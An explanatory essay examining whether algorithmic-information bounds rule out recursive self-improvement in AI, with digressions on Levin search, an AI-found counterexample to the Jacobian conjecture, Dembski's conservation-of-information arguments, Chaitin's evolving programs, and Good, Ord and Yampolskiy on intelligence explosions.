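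The figure of 10²⁰ games is deliberately exaggerated. Playing that many at a million per second would take about three million years, and the real AlphaZero became superhuman after far fewer. The conclusion holds for any number of games that is easy to write down.

File size doesn't distinguish the two versions. If the network has 25 million weights of 32 bits each, both files have 800 million bits. Ordinary compression software would shrink neither much, because the starting weights came from a pseudo-random number generator. But the training code, the seed and the number of games describe each file completely in perhaps a few million bits.

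This assumes that the training run is exactly repeatable. When thousands of processors play games in parallel, small differences in timing change the order in which the games reach the learner, and the final weights depend on that order. These differences are external input and may add many bits to the complexity of the weights, but nobody would expect the extra bits to make AlphaZero play better, so this is another case where complexity increases and capability does not.

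Kolmogorov complexity treats the untrained and trained versions of AlphaZero as nearly the same because it ignores how long a program takes to produce its output. Capability, as most people use the word, depends partly on that time. One could object that the untrained version already has the trained version's ability in some sense, because it could play 10²⁰ games against itself before making its first move. Similarly, if one AI builds another that solves a problem, we can say that the first AI solved it. According to the comment, this description is acceptable but leaves out the second AI, which exists and can act immediately.

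### A civilisation that unfolds from 400 bits

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky takes the contrast to an extreme with a hypothetical 400-bit program that has unlimited memory and simulates an entire universe. Life evolves there and develops science, and after a very long time a network of superintelligences spans the universe. The program then shows the inhabitants a message with a problem, instructions for replying, and a threat to destroy their universe if the answer is wrong.

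Taken together, everything this civilisation has ever learned has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 400 bits. The programmer is far more complex, because specifying one particular human brain takes far more than 400 bits. A single inhabitant can also be much more complex than the civilisation, just as the Earth can be more complex than the universe. But the civilisation could solve problems that neither the inhabitant nor the programmer could.

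Nobody has written such a program or proved that 400 bits would be enough. Yudkowsky's evidence is our own universe, whose laws might fit into about 500 bits. If so, and if nothing enters the universe from outside, all of human mathematics arose inside a closed system of very low complexity. The 500-bit estimate treats every possible outcome of a quantum measurement as part of the universe. If only one outcome of each measurement is real, the outcomes add random bits to the universe's history, but those bits are unlikely to be the source of human mathematics. The endgame tables are a small-scale example of a short program producing something very useful.

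The essay also uses the halting problem to identify the logical mistake behind the argument. Suppose a program p correctly decides, for every program of up to N bits, whether that program ever stops. We can write a second program that runs p on the second program's own text, then runs forever if p outputs "stops" and stops if p outputs "runs forever". Since p is wrong about the second program, the second program must be longer than N bits. It consists of p and a few extra lines with a total length of c bits, so p must have at least N − c bits.

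A program that solves the halting problem for all programs up to N bits must have a complexity of at least about N. This complexity is necessary but not sufficient, so some people are wrong to infer that a program can solve more cases just by becoming more complex. Adding random data that the program never uses makes it more complex but no more capable. Legg's theorem likewise leaves open whether a complex predictor is good at anything.

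In practice, a program's generality falls far short of its complexity. Yudkowsky writes that it would be a mistake to expect a Turing machine with 500 states (roughly, lines in its table of rules) to decide the halting problem for machines of nearly 500 states. He "would drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine could do it for all machines of up to 50 states.

External input would not easily help either. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether each program halts. A program that sees the light cannot know that the answers are right unless its designer happened to build it to trust the light. A proof written in the sky would be more useful, because the program could check it. But a closed program with enough memory can write out every series of observations it might make, along with its reaction to each. This list includes every proof that could appear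 in the sky, and each proof is valid whether or not it ever appears there.

Yudkowsky accepts one limit on a closed mind. If the known laws of physics are right, it should not be able to solve Busy Beaver(100), which means finding the longest time a 100-state Turing machine can run before it stops. This limit is very distant, since he expects that even a civilisation of unlimited size and duration would fail to solve the problem. A closed program on a laptop would run out of time and memory long before this limit mattered.

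### One short program for every checkable problem

A method of Levin's from 1973, known as universal search, makes the case against step 2 without any imaginary universes. It applies to problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It works in phases, numbered by k:

1. In phase k, run every program of up to k bits. A program of length l gets 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps, so the time halves with each extra bit of length.
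2. Check everything the programs print, and stop at the first correct solution.
3. If there is none, start phase k + 1.

Because every program marks its own end, the shares of time in phase k add up to at most 2ᵏ steps. Suppose that some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It succeeds at the latest in the first phase where 2ᵏ⁻ˡ is at least t. In that phase 2ᵏ is less than 2 · 2ˡ · t, and all the phases up to that point together take less than twice as long as the last one. So universal search finds a solution in fewer than

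4 · 2ˡ · t

steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs.

The factor 4 · 2ˡ depends on the length of the best program, not on the size of the problem. If someone discovers a factoring algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with the number of digits, the running time of universal search already grew that slowly before the discovery. Universal search needs only an interpreter, a loop and a checker, perhaps a few thousand bits of code.

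The factor also makes the method useless for most purposes. It is about four billion if the best program has 30 bits, and about 4 × 10³⁰¹ if it has 1,000. In 2002, Hutter described a variant that reduces the factor to 5. It spends part of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem correctly within a certain time, and runs the program with the best proven speed. The time needed to find the proof is a separate constant, which does not grow with the problem but can be as large as 2 to the power of the proof's length. The variant also excludes any program without such a proof.

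Universal search is therefore nearly optimal if time hardly matters, and a more complex program could not do much better. It can only save time, by containing a good method from the start instead of searching for one. If the best method is 1,000 bits long, a program that already contains it avoids the slowdown factor of 4 × 10³⁰¹.

A closed parent can run the search once and store the method it finds in its successor, so the successor doesn't have to search again. By the non-increase bound, the successor's complexity is hardly higher than the parent's. Blind search would rarely succeed, but the parent can narrow the search by reasoning, since each bit of the method it works out beforehand halves what is left to search.

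### Comparing only the shortest programs

Defenders of step 2 can restrict it to the shortest programs. For a given task, let m(s) be the length of the shortest program that scores at least s. A program that scores 80 also scores at least 70, so m(80) cannot be less than m(70). So the shortest program for a higher score is never shorter than the one for a lower score.

This version is true, but it has little bearing on real programs. A program that people wrote, or that training produced, is almost certainly far longer than the shortest one with the same score, so it can improve a great deal before its complexity limits it. And without a time limit, m(s) barely rises for many tasks. One short program can play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation of the game, so the shortest program that scores well and the shortest that plays perfectly are both very short.

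With a limit of one second per move, m(s) can rise steeply, because a program may need many terabytes of stored results to play every ending correctly. But the length of the shortest program that meets a time limit differs from K, so the non-increase bound does not apply to it. The chess program with the generator can write a successor with terabytes of tables, so by this measure it can exceed its own length as far as its time and storage allow. Legg's theorem has the same difficulty once running time is counted.

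Some measures of complexity take time into account. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and Charles Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time a nearly shortest program needs to produce a string. Coin flips have little depth because the quickest way to print them is to copy them out, while the endgame tables have a lot. Both measures can rise when a closed program runs for a long time, so neither could replace K in step 1.

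### A counterexample that took 87 years to find

Many mathematical results are short, easy to check and hard to find. A recent one concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that the map can then be reversed everywhere, and by polynomials.

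On 19 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. It is a map of three variables:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains how to check the counterexample. The determinant is −2 everywhere, which routine algebra confirms. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. At the second point, xy is −3/2 and 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first polynomial gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the result with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026, entry dated 20 July).

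According to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87-year-old mathematical conjecture*, the counterexample is 216 characters long. At eight bits each, that is 1,728 bits, so adding it to a program raises the program's complexity by at most about that much. The increase is smaller still for a closed program, because a few lines of code are enough to describe a counterexample. A short program could go through all maps with whole-number coefficients, calculate each determinant, and look for two points that the map sends to the same result, and it would eventually print a counterexample.

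That program would be hopelessly slow, because even an alphabet of only 15 symbols gives about 10²⁵⁴ strings of 216 characters. A search that uses the structure of the problem is not obviously better. Tao notes that the map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero for the determinant to be constant. The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total. Because there are so many more conditions than coefficients, Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

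Once the example was known, mathematicians found an idea that makes it much less mysterious. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, which usually has three different linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three pairs give the same product, and the multiplication cannot be reversed. If the two polynomials have no root in common, though, a small change in them leaves it clear which factor was which, so the multiplication can be reversed locally. The remaining work is to cut the problem down to three dimensions so that the pairs of polynomials correspond exactly to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one kind of cut achieves this, but does not have a fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

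*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) uses the geometry to construct counterexamples in every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) aims to show how someone could have found one without AI, using only very elementary mathematics. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985.

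Fable's weights contain a great deal of human mathematics, which presumably made the search feasible, so the discovery is not evidence that a very simple program could have found the map in a reasonable time. But the people who had worked on the conjecture for decades also knew that mathematics, and finding the map required no new observations of the world. Measured by description length, the discovery is worth at most 1,728 bits, no more than 216 characters typed at random.

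### Facts that only observation can supply

Description length does matter for facts that a program cannot work out, like the result of a coin flip in another room. A program that correctly answers a million independent yes-or-no questions of this kind must have a complexity of at least about a million bits, so step 2 holds almost exactly for such tasks.

Most practical tasks combine such facts with computation. A program that plans car journeys, for instance, needs a road map. Suppose the map of a country has a complexity of a billion bits. A closed program that does not already have most of those bits cannot produce the map, however long it runs. But once it has the map, it can calculate and store the fastest routes between all the main junctions, which adds almost nothing to K and lets its successor answer in a thousandth of a second instead of a minute.

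The number of bits needed to state a fact is also a poor measure of how much the fact matters. If a country has 16 million stretches of road, a message naming the one that closed this morning needs only 24 bits. A route-planning program that does not receive the message will keep sending drivers to the closed road, however much it computes.

*Complexity and Intelligence* similarly argues that looking at the stars is a good way to find out where one is in the universe, but a poor way to learn mathematics that one could not have learned from an equally large simulation. The comment about AlphaZero also concedes to @atroyn that some of the world's complexity "can't be deduced from an armchair". It adds that people who expect recursive self-improvement do not deny this. They expect a program to gain by drawing more conclusions from what it already has and by collecting more data.

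On the mailing list in 2008, McCabe went further and called the issue moot, because any real device receives input of enormous complexity. McCabe was right about the total number of bits, since a single day of video can exceed the complexity of most programs. But a program can still lack a particular fact if none of its input is relevant to that fact.

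## Conservation of information in intelligent design

The claim that a closed process cannot gain information also appears in arguments about biology. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, has argued since the 1990s that natural processes cannot create the information in living things, so it must come from an intelligent source. He bases this view, known as intelligent design, on a "law of conservation of information", which is not Levin's law.

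Dembski first stated the law for what he called complex specified information. Reviewing his book *No Free Lunch* in 2002, Shallit explained that an event has this property, roughly, if it matches a pattern that is improbable and that an intelligent agent could describe from background knowledge. A typed page of Shakespeare has it, but an equally improbable page of random letters does not, because it matches no pattern anyone could have described beforehand. Dembski held that algorithms, chance and combinations of the two cannot produce complex specified information. He found it in the flagellum, the rotating tail with which the bacterium *E. coli* swims, and concluded that the flagellum has no natural explanation.

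Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, found significant errors in this reasoning and saw no reason to accept its conclusions. One problem is that a string's probability depends on the process assumed to produce it. A one-line program can print a million zeros. If the standard is fair coin flips, which would produce that simple pattern with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the program has created a million bits of specified information and the law of conservation of information is false. If the standard is the program itself, the probability is 1 and the string contains no specified information. The example then doesn't violate the law, but nobody can say that a flagellum contains specified information without first knowing how probable evolution makes it.

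### Active information

Dembski later recast the argument in terms of search, working with Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University. Let p be the probability that a blind search, which guesses at random, finds a target within a certain number of guesses. Let q be the probability that an assisted search finds it within the same number. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, measure the assistance by the active information,

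log₂(q/p).

If help makes a search eight times as likely to succeed, the active information is three bits.

Dembski's illustration in Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025) is a hunt for an Easter egg in which a guide calls out "warmer" or "colder". A hunt for a hidden string of 20 bits gives exact figures. After each guess, the guide reports how many bits match the target. The searcher proceeds as follows:

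1. Guess any string and note its score.
2. Flip the first bit and guess again. If the score rises, keep the change. If it falls, undo it.
3. Do the same with each of the other 19 bits in turn.

The first guess and the 20 flips make 21 guesses, which are certain to include the target, so the search's probability of success, q, is 1. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so 21 different blind guesses have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including the target. The active information is log₂(1,048,576/21), or about 15.6 bits.

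The information came from the feedback. In a blind search, a wrong guess rules out one string in a million. Here, each flip settles one bit, which halves the number of possible targets. The 21 scores together determine the target, so they supply 20 bits. The active information is lower because 21 blind guesses are already worth about 4.4 bits. The guide needs access to the target to compute the scores, so the scores are external input that has mutual information with the target. Up to this point, Dembski and Marks's accounting agrees with algorithmic information theory.

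Active information and Kolmogorov complexity give different results when a program can compute the target. Suppose a program receives the product of two 20-bit primes, and the target is the smaller prime. The program finds it by trial division, so its first guess is correct. A blind guess would have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being correct, so the active information is 20 bits. The program needed no hints, because the product already determined the answer. Active information therefore counts the results of computation, which add almost nothing to Kolmogorov complexity.

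Dembski's most recent full statement of the law, a 2025 monograph in the journal *BIO-Complexity*, begins with evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by mutation and selection. He claims that the information they output "always needed first to be programmed into them". Critics answered in *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a forum thread that Roy started. One discussed the Steiner tree problem of finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. Dembski, Marks and their colleague Winston Ewert had found where a programmer had tuned such an algorithm. But the tuning was the same for every set of points, so it could not contain the answer for any particular set. The programmer has to supply a way to measure a network's length, and the program can then find a short network that the programmer has never seen.

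### The price of a good search

Dembski's main question about his Easter egg hunt example is where the guide's knowledge came from. In *The Conservation of Information* (2006), he argued that finding a good search takes at least as much information as the original search would have taken. Dembski and Marks developed the idea in *The Search for a Search* (2010). In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, which introduces the 2025 monograph, Dembski compared the law of conservation of information to the second law of thermodynamics, because both state only what cannot happen.

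Dembski (2026), in *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity*, bases the law on a simple inequality. Let E be an event, such as finding the target, and let F be something that makes E more likely, such as a good guide. P(E|F) is the probability of E when F holds. E can happen with F or without it, so P(E) is at least P(F) × P(E|F), the probability that both happen. Therefore

P(F) ≤ P(E) / P(E|F).

If an event F raises the probability of an event E from p to q, then F has a probability of at most p/q. In bits, the improbability of F, −log₂ P(F), is therefore at least the active information it provides, log₂(q/p). For example, rolling an even number raises the probability of having rolled a six from 1/6 to 1/3, so the probability of an even number is at most 1/2, and in this case it equals 1/2.

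The 20-bit search also satisfies the inequality. Each string has one possible guide, which leads the searcher to that string. A randomly chosen guide has a one in 1,048,576 chance of leading to the right target, well below the limit of one in 50,000. A searcher with a random guide therefore does no better than one who guesses blindly.

The inequality is a theorem, but it does not by itself imply that anything is improbable. In Dembski's first example, E is wet ground and F is rain. In a rainy city, both are common and the inequality still holds, because P(E) is the probability of wet ground from all causes, including rain. To show that F is improbable, one must first show that E is improbable even after allowing for F.

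Dembski treats the search as blind. He discusses a program in Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* that evolves the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL by keeping the strings that match it best. Random typing would produce the phrase once in about 10⁴⁰ attempts, and Dembski infers that an algorithm that reliably finds it is at least as improbable as typing the phrase at random. This is right if the algorithm is a random draw from a collection in which all target phrases are equally likely. Dawkins chose the phrase, so the information there did come from a person. But to apply the argument to nature, Dembski has to assume that natural environments are similarly random draws.

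### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch* based a similar assumption on a 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready. The theorem covers methods that examine possibilities one at a time, without repeats, and learn the score of each. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores, all such methods do equally well. Häggström's 2007 paper *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

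In the 20-bit search, one string scores 20, twenty strings score 19, and so on. If someone shuffles these scores among all the strings, a score of 19 no longer means the target is one flip away, and every method needs about 524,000 guesses on average.

Dembski applied the theorem to DNA. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible sequences as long as the human genome, so blind search could never find one that produces a complex animal. By the theorem, no other method does better on average. He concluded that evolution could succeed only if its method or its fitness landscape (the fitness of each DNA sequence) already contained the information needed to find such a sequence.

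Wolpert called Dembski's use of the no free lunch theorem "fatally informal and imprecise" (quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Icons of ID*, 2004). He objected that species evolve together and do not all search one fixed landscape (quoted by Applied Intelligent Design, 2012, a blog that defends Dembski). Häggström thinks this objection misses the main error, because a version of the theorem is easy to prove for species that evolve together. Dembski's supporters also had a reply to the objection. Eric Holloway argued that critics who call evolution more complicated than the theorem's model accept that the theorem applies to evolution (reported in The Panda's Thumb's *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again*, 2011).

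Häggström's own objection applies to the simplest case, one species in a fixed environment. Averaging over all landscapes is the same as giving each DNA sequence a random fitness, independently of the others. Changing one letter of a healthy animal's genome would then be as harmful as writing a new genome at random. Children are born with dozens of new mutations, so humans could not exist in such a landscape. In real landscapes, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering. Clustering makes small steps a good way to search.

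Dembski replies that a landscape this favourable is itself improbable. He makes this argument about a fitness "mountain" in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast ID The Future. Häggström finds such a landscape unsurprising, because similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature. A participant in the forum thread on Dembski's monograph argues that forces weaken quickly with distance, so a chemical reaction in one part of the body has little effect on proteins in a distant part. Many genes therefore act almost independently, which makes the landscape much smoother than a random one. The participant adds that the monograph responds to a claim that all fitness landscapes are smooth, but critics had claimed only that many are.

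Díaz-Pachón and Marks (2021) defend the uniform distribution as a baseline because it has the greatest entropy and so assumes least about the outcome. That is a reason to start from it when one knows nothing about a process. However, as Häggström points out, uniform distributions are rarely good models of physical or biological systems. The baseline also depends on how one lists the possibilities. If all 20-bit strings are equally likely, the string of 20 zeros has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. If each possible number of ones, from 0 to 20, is equally likely, that string has a probability of 1 in 21. A search that always finds it on the first guess has 20 bits of active information by the first baseline and 4.4 by the second.

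### Selection as an input

Selection by an environment adds information to genomes. Suppose an antibiotic kills all but one in a billion bacteria, and the survivors live because of a mutation that blocks the drug. Mutation made many random changes, and the drug determined which of them remained. The survivors' genomes now contain information about the drug, and selection supplied up to about 30 bits of it. The drug only has to affect some cells differently from others for this to happen, without any target or knowledge of bacteria.

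The two sides of the debate largely agree that evolution draws its information from an existing source. One of Dembski's critics in the forum thread says that the information comes from the environment that determines the selection. Chaitin's *A philosophical perspective on a metatheory of biological evolution* describes the usual view similarly, saying that evolution increases the genome's information about the environment until organisms are fully adapted. Dembski, in a reply to the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, wrote that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information".

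Intelligent design and the Kolmogorov-complexity arguments differ on whether the environment's information needs an intelligent source. In ID The Future's *Irreducible Intelligence*, Dembski allows three ultimate sources: information that was there from the beginning, pure chance, and an intelligence that nothing simpler explains. Algorithmic information theory gives no reason to prefer the third, since a short program can produce an intricate world and random events can supply any remaining bits.

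A word game in the monograph shows how much a search's success depends on its environment. Starting from the word A, a player changes or adds letters, and every step must be a word on a standard computer word list. Dembski reports that an exhaustive search of the possible paths could not reach OBEY or TOFU. A forum participant with a larger dictionary reached OBEY through AY, BY and BEY. The search failed because the list omitted some of the steps, and biologists would have to determine whether evolution in nature lacks similar steps.

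### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin, whose incompleteness theorem shows limits on what a formal system can prove about complexity, tried to put Darwin's theory on a mathematical basis by studying programs that mutate. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) starts with a single organism, a program that prints a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is a program that reads the current organism and writes a new one. A mutation of n bits occurs with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the new organism replaces the old one only if it is fitter.

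Chaitin measures progress by BB(N), the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print. This function grows faster than any function a program can compute. Trying programs at random reaches BB(N) after about 2ᴺ mutations. If someone chooses the mutations in the best order, about N are enough. Chaitin calls this case "intelligent design" and notes that he is the designer. His main result is that random mutations that build on earlier successes take only about N² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. For N = 1,000, that is on the order of a million mutations, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying programs at random.

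The proof uses the halting probability Ω. Some organisms contain a number and run all programs in turns until the contributions of those that have halted add up to it. If the number is smaller than Ω, the organism eventually stops, and the closer the number is to Ω, the longer it runs and the larger the result it prints. If the number is greater than Ω, the organism runs forever.

One family of mutations raises this number by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose Ω is 0.64 and the organism starts at 0. Adding 1/2 gives 0.5, which is below Ω, so the new organism survives. Adding 1/4 then gives 0.75, which is too high, so the new organism never halts and the old one stays. Adding 1/8 to 0.5 gives 0.625, so the new organism survives. Each result reveals about one more binary digit of Ω. The mutation that adds 2⁻ᵏ needs only enough bits to specify k, so it turns up after a number of tries roughly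 proportional to k. The first N of these mutations therefore take about N² tries to occur in the right order. Mutations that occur in the wrong order do no harm.

Because of the halting problem, Chaitin's model needs an oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer. By Levin's law, random mutations alone would contain almost no information about Ω, so the information comes from the oracle, whose verdicts supply up to one bit each. Chaitin notes that the sequence of verdicts cannot be compressible, because Ω would then be compressible too. A time limit could replace the oracle, but it would reject the organisms with the most information about Ω, because they take longest to finish.

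Chaitin's second model relies much less on its oracle. Its organisms are programs for functions in a simple language with only limited loops, and a faster-growing function is fitter. One mutation measures how deeply the organism nests its loops and writes a function that grows faster than anything possible at that depth. For example, it turns doubling into an exponential, and an exponential into a tower of powers. The model uses an oracle to reject bad mutations, but this mutation always succeeds, so a closed program could apply it repeatedly without an oracle. The program's fitness would rise forever while its Kolmogorov complexity grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as in Mahoney's model.

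Ewert, Dembski and Marks replied to Chaitin in a paper summarised in Evolution News and Views' *BIO-Complexity Paper* (2014). They treat the halting oracle as a source of active information, like the guide that counts matching bits, and object that Chaitin's organisms can be any length and run for any amount of time. Both points are fair. Chaitin questions his own use of the oracle to weed out mutations that never finish, and calls the theory at best a sketch. But they also conclude that only a designer can provide active information, which nothing in the model supports. The antibiotic example shows that an ordinary environment can provide feedback too, although it cannot decide the halting problem.

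Chaitin published a book on the theory in 2012 but had no way to test it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018). Hector Zenil was among those trying to revive it, and he later wrote about language models trained on their own output.

### Two theorems and two assumptions

Dembski's argument and the three-step argument about self-improvement each combine a sound theorem with a doubtful assumption.

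| | Self-improvement | Dembski's law |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of information | Length of the shortest program that prints a string | Negative logarithm of a probability |
| Theorem | A program without input prints a successor at most a constant more complex than itself | Whatever raises a probability from p to q has a probability of at most p/q |
| Assumption | A more capable program must be more complex | Nature drew its environments blindly |
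| Gain from computing alone | Almost none | Can be large |
| Effect of a different convention | A new programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed number of bits | A new baseline can change the measure by any amount |

Dembski's measure and Kolmogorov complexity can give very different values for the same sequence. A run of a million heads from a fair coin has a million bits of information by Dembski's measure, since its probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, but almost no Kolmogorov complexity. An argument therefore cannot apply one theory's non-increase bound to "information" in the other.

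The meaning of "information" also shifts within each argument. In the argument about self-improvement, it shifts from description length to ability. In Dembski's, it shifts from improbability under blind guessing to knowledge that someone must have had. Dembski's shift looks harmless in the 20-bit search because the guide does know the target, but in the antibiotic example nobody has to know anything.

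### Claims about artificial intelligence

Dembski also applies his law to computers. In its summary of the 2025 conversation, Mind Matters describes the law as requiring any system that solves a complex problem to contain the necessary information or have access to it. In that conversation, Dembski calls artificial general intelligence (a machine that thinks and reasons as people do) a myth and an "idol". He argues that people learn to drive from far less data than Tesla's system, which trains on billions of video frames. In January 2026, he discussed the law and large language models on the podcast ID The Future.

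The principle is true in Levin's sense but rules out little, because a problem's statement often contains all the information needed to solve it, as with the chess endgame tables and the Jacobian conjecture. The comparison with human drivers is about how efficiently a system learns. New drivers also start with years of seeing and moving, and with whatever evolution built into their brains. Even if people do learn from less data, that does not prove that no program could.

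Levin's conservation theorem would limit human minds as well as computers, unless human thought does something that no program can. In the forum thread *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, one participant defined intelligence as the ability to create specified information (in Levin's sense) from nothing, and inferred that intelligence must be a halting oracle. Another replied that there was no evidence that people have this ability. The critic added that nobody can measure mutual information in Levin's sense, so it is unclear how to design an experiment that would settle the question.

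## How the argument has fared in debates about an intelligence explosion

People argued about whether a machine can surpass its maker well before anyone defined Kolmogorov complexity. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked the question in the title of a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, which appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, according to the bibliography at ashby.info. He answered yes, provided that the machine gets new ways of playing from a random source and keeps the ones that win. One argument for the opposite answer is that all of the machine's chess comes from the designer, so it cannot contain more knowledge of chess than the designer has.

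In terms of algorithmic information theory, the random source supplies external input with almost no information about chess. The rules determine which variations win, and a designer can write down the rules without knowing what follows from them. The machine could also do without the random source. Suppose a designer leaves 20 yes-or-no choices open in a chess program because nobody knows which settings are best. That makes 1,048,576 versions, and a knockout tournament between them takes 1,048,575 matches. The winner may well beat the designer at chess, but its complexity is at most a constant above that of the original program, which already contained the tournament code.

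### When better designers lead to an explosion

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion is about ability and does not mention information. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and concludes that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

That conclusion needs a further assumption about how much each generation gains. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this assumption explicit in a version of the argument that Yampolskiy summarises. If an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system, small gains compound into a very large one. With a gain of 10 percent per generation, the fiftieth descendant is about 117 times as capable as the first system. Chalmers notes that this could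 fail because the abilities we care about might have little to do with the ability to design software.

Gains can also shrink. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and soon there is nothing left to gain. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the total would never reach 25 percent. Such a program gets faster at finding the improvements it could already find, but does not learn to find new ones.

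The time each round of self-improvement takes matters as much as the size of the gains. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the mathematics of the most explosive cases and found that this generation time is the decisive quantity.

- If each takes six months, capability doubles every six months. This is fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth.
- If each takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. They add up to 12 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into a year.
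- If the nth generation takes 6/n months, the times are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum grows without limit. About 31 generations fit into two years and nearly 1,700 into four. Growth is much faster than exponential, but capability is finite at every date.

Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the generation time falls rapidly to zero, and concludes that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggested.

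All three cases are compatible with the non-increase bound. Under Mahoney's bound, 1,700 generations without external input can add at most about 18 bits, plus a constant, to a program's Kolmogorov complexity, whether they take four years or 850. The bound therefore cannot be used to distinguish an intelligence explosion from slow improvement.

### Yampolskiy's limits and a proof by contradiction

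Yampolskiy's 2015 paper collects many objections to recursive self-improvement. Some come from physics, since the speed of light and quantum noise limit any computer. Others come from the tasks themselves, since a program that plays checkers perfectly cannot get better at it, and no program, however intelligent, can solve the halting problem. Testing is also difficult because, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. Yampolskiy accepts that a parent program can avoid this obstacle by designing its successor instead of picking an arbitrary program. Even then, a change may improve the successor's chess but harm its poker, and errors too small to notice may accumulate over generations until they do damage.

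One objection is that a system that becomes more complex as it improves may lose the ability to analyse itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works. This would matter most for a program that requires proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by changing its code and testing the result, without fully understanding the language model it used.

Yampolskiy also compares self-improvement to perpetual motion. If intelligence is a resource like energy, he argues, a system cannot produce more of it, just as a machine cannot run without fuel. But a computer that receives no data still receives electricity, which it can use to search and test. The non-increase bound does not concern energy. Alongside this comparison, he repeats the claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, which is false without the added constant.

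The paper then gives a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible:

1. Suppose that a program R cannot solve a certain problem.
2. Suppose that R rewrites its own code, and that the new version solves the problem.
3. R did the rewriting itself, so the rewriting was part of R's way of solving the problem.
4. R could therefore solve the problem after all, which contradicts step 1.

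The proof works if "can solve" means "would eventually solve, with unlimited time and memory". In that sense, no program can write a better solver than itself, and Lu later stated a similar point precisely in a theorem about self-revising agents. The proof fails if the problem has to be solved by a deadline.

Suppose a program forecasts tomorrow's weather from this morning's measurements. The forecast is due by evening, but the program takes 48 hours to run. It then spends a month finding a faster method and writing a successor that needs only two hours. By step 3, the original could already forecast tomorrow's weather, because it could write the successor and then run it. But that would take a month and two hours, while the successor can deliver a forecast on time every day.

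The proof also conflicts with the paper's own definition of improvement, which includes solving the same problems faster. Yampolskiy's overall judgment is milder than the proof. He thinks present systems are probably very far from the limits he lists, so a program that came close to them would look like a superintelligence to us even if it eventually stopped improving.

### The argument of 2023 and the shortest programs

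The Twitter user @atroyn put Kolmogorov complexity at the centre of the case. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of the thread, whose steps are these:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program expresses more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex than a less intelligent one.
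4. If a simpler program predicted the world as well as program p1 does, the complexity of p1 would not be the minimum for that level of intelligence, which is a contradiction.
5. Self-improvement requires p1 to output a program p2 that predicts better and is therefore more complex.
6. No program can output a more complex program.

Step 6 is correct up to a constant, but step 4 is mistaken. The complexity of p1 is the length of the shortest description of p1 itself, including the peculiarities of how it predicts. A much shorter program may predict equally well in a different way.

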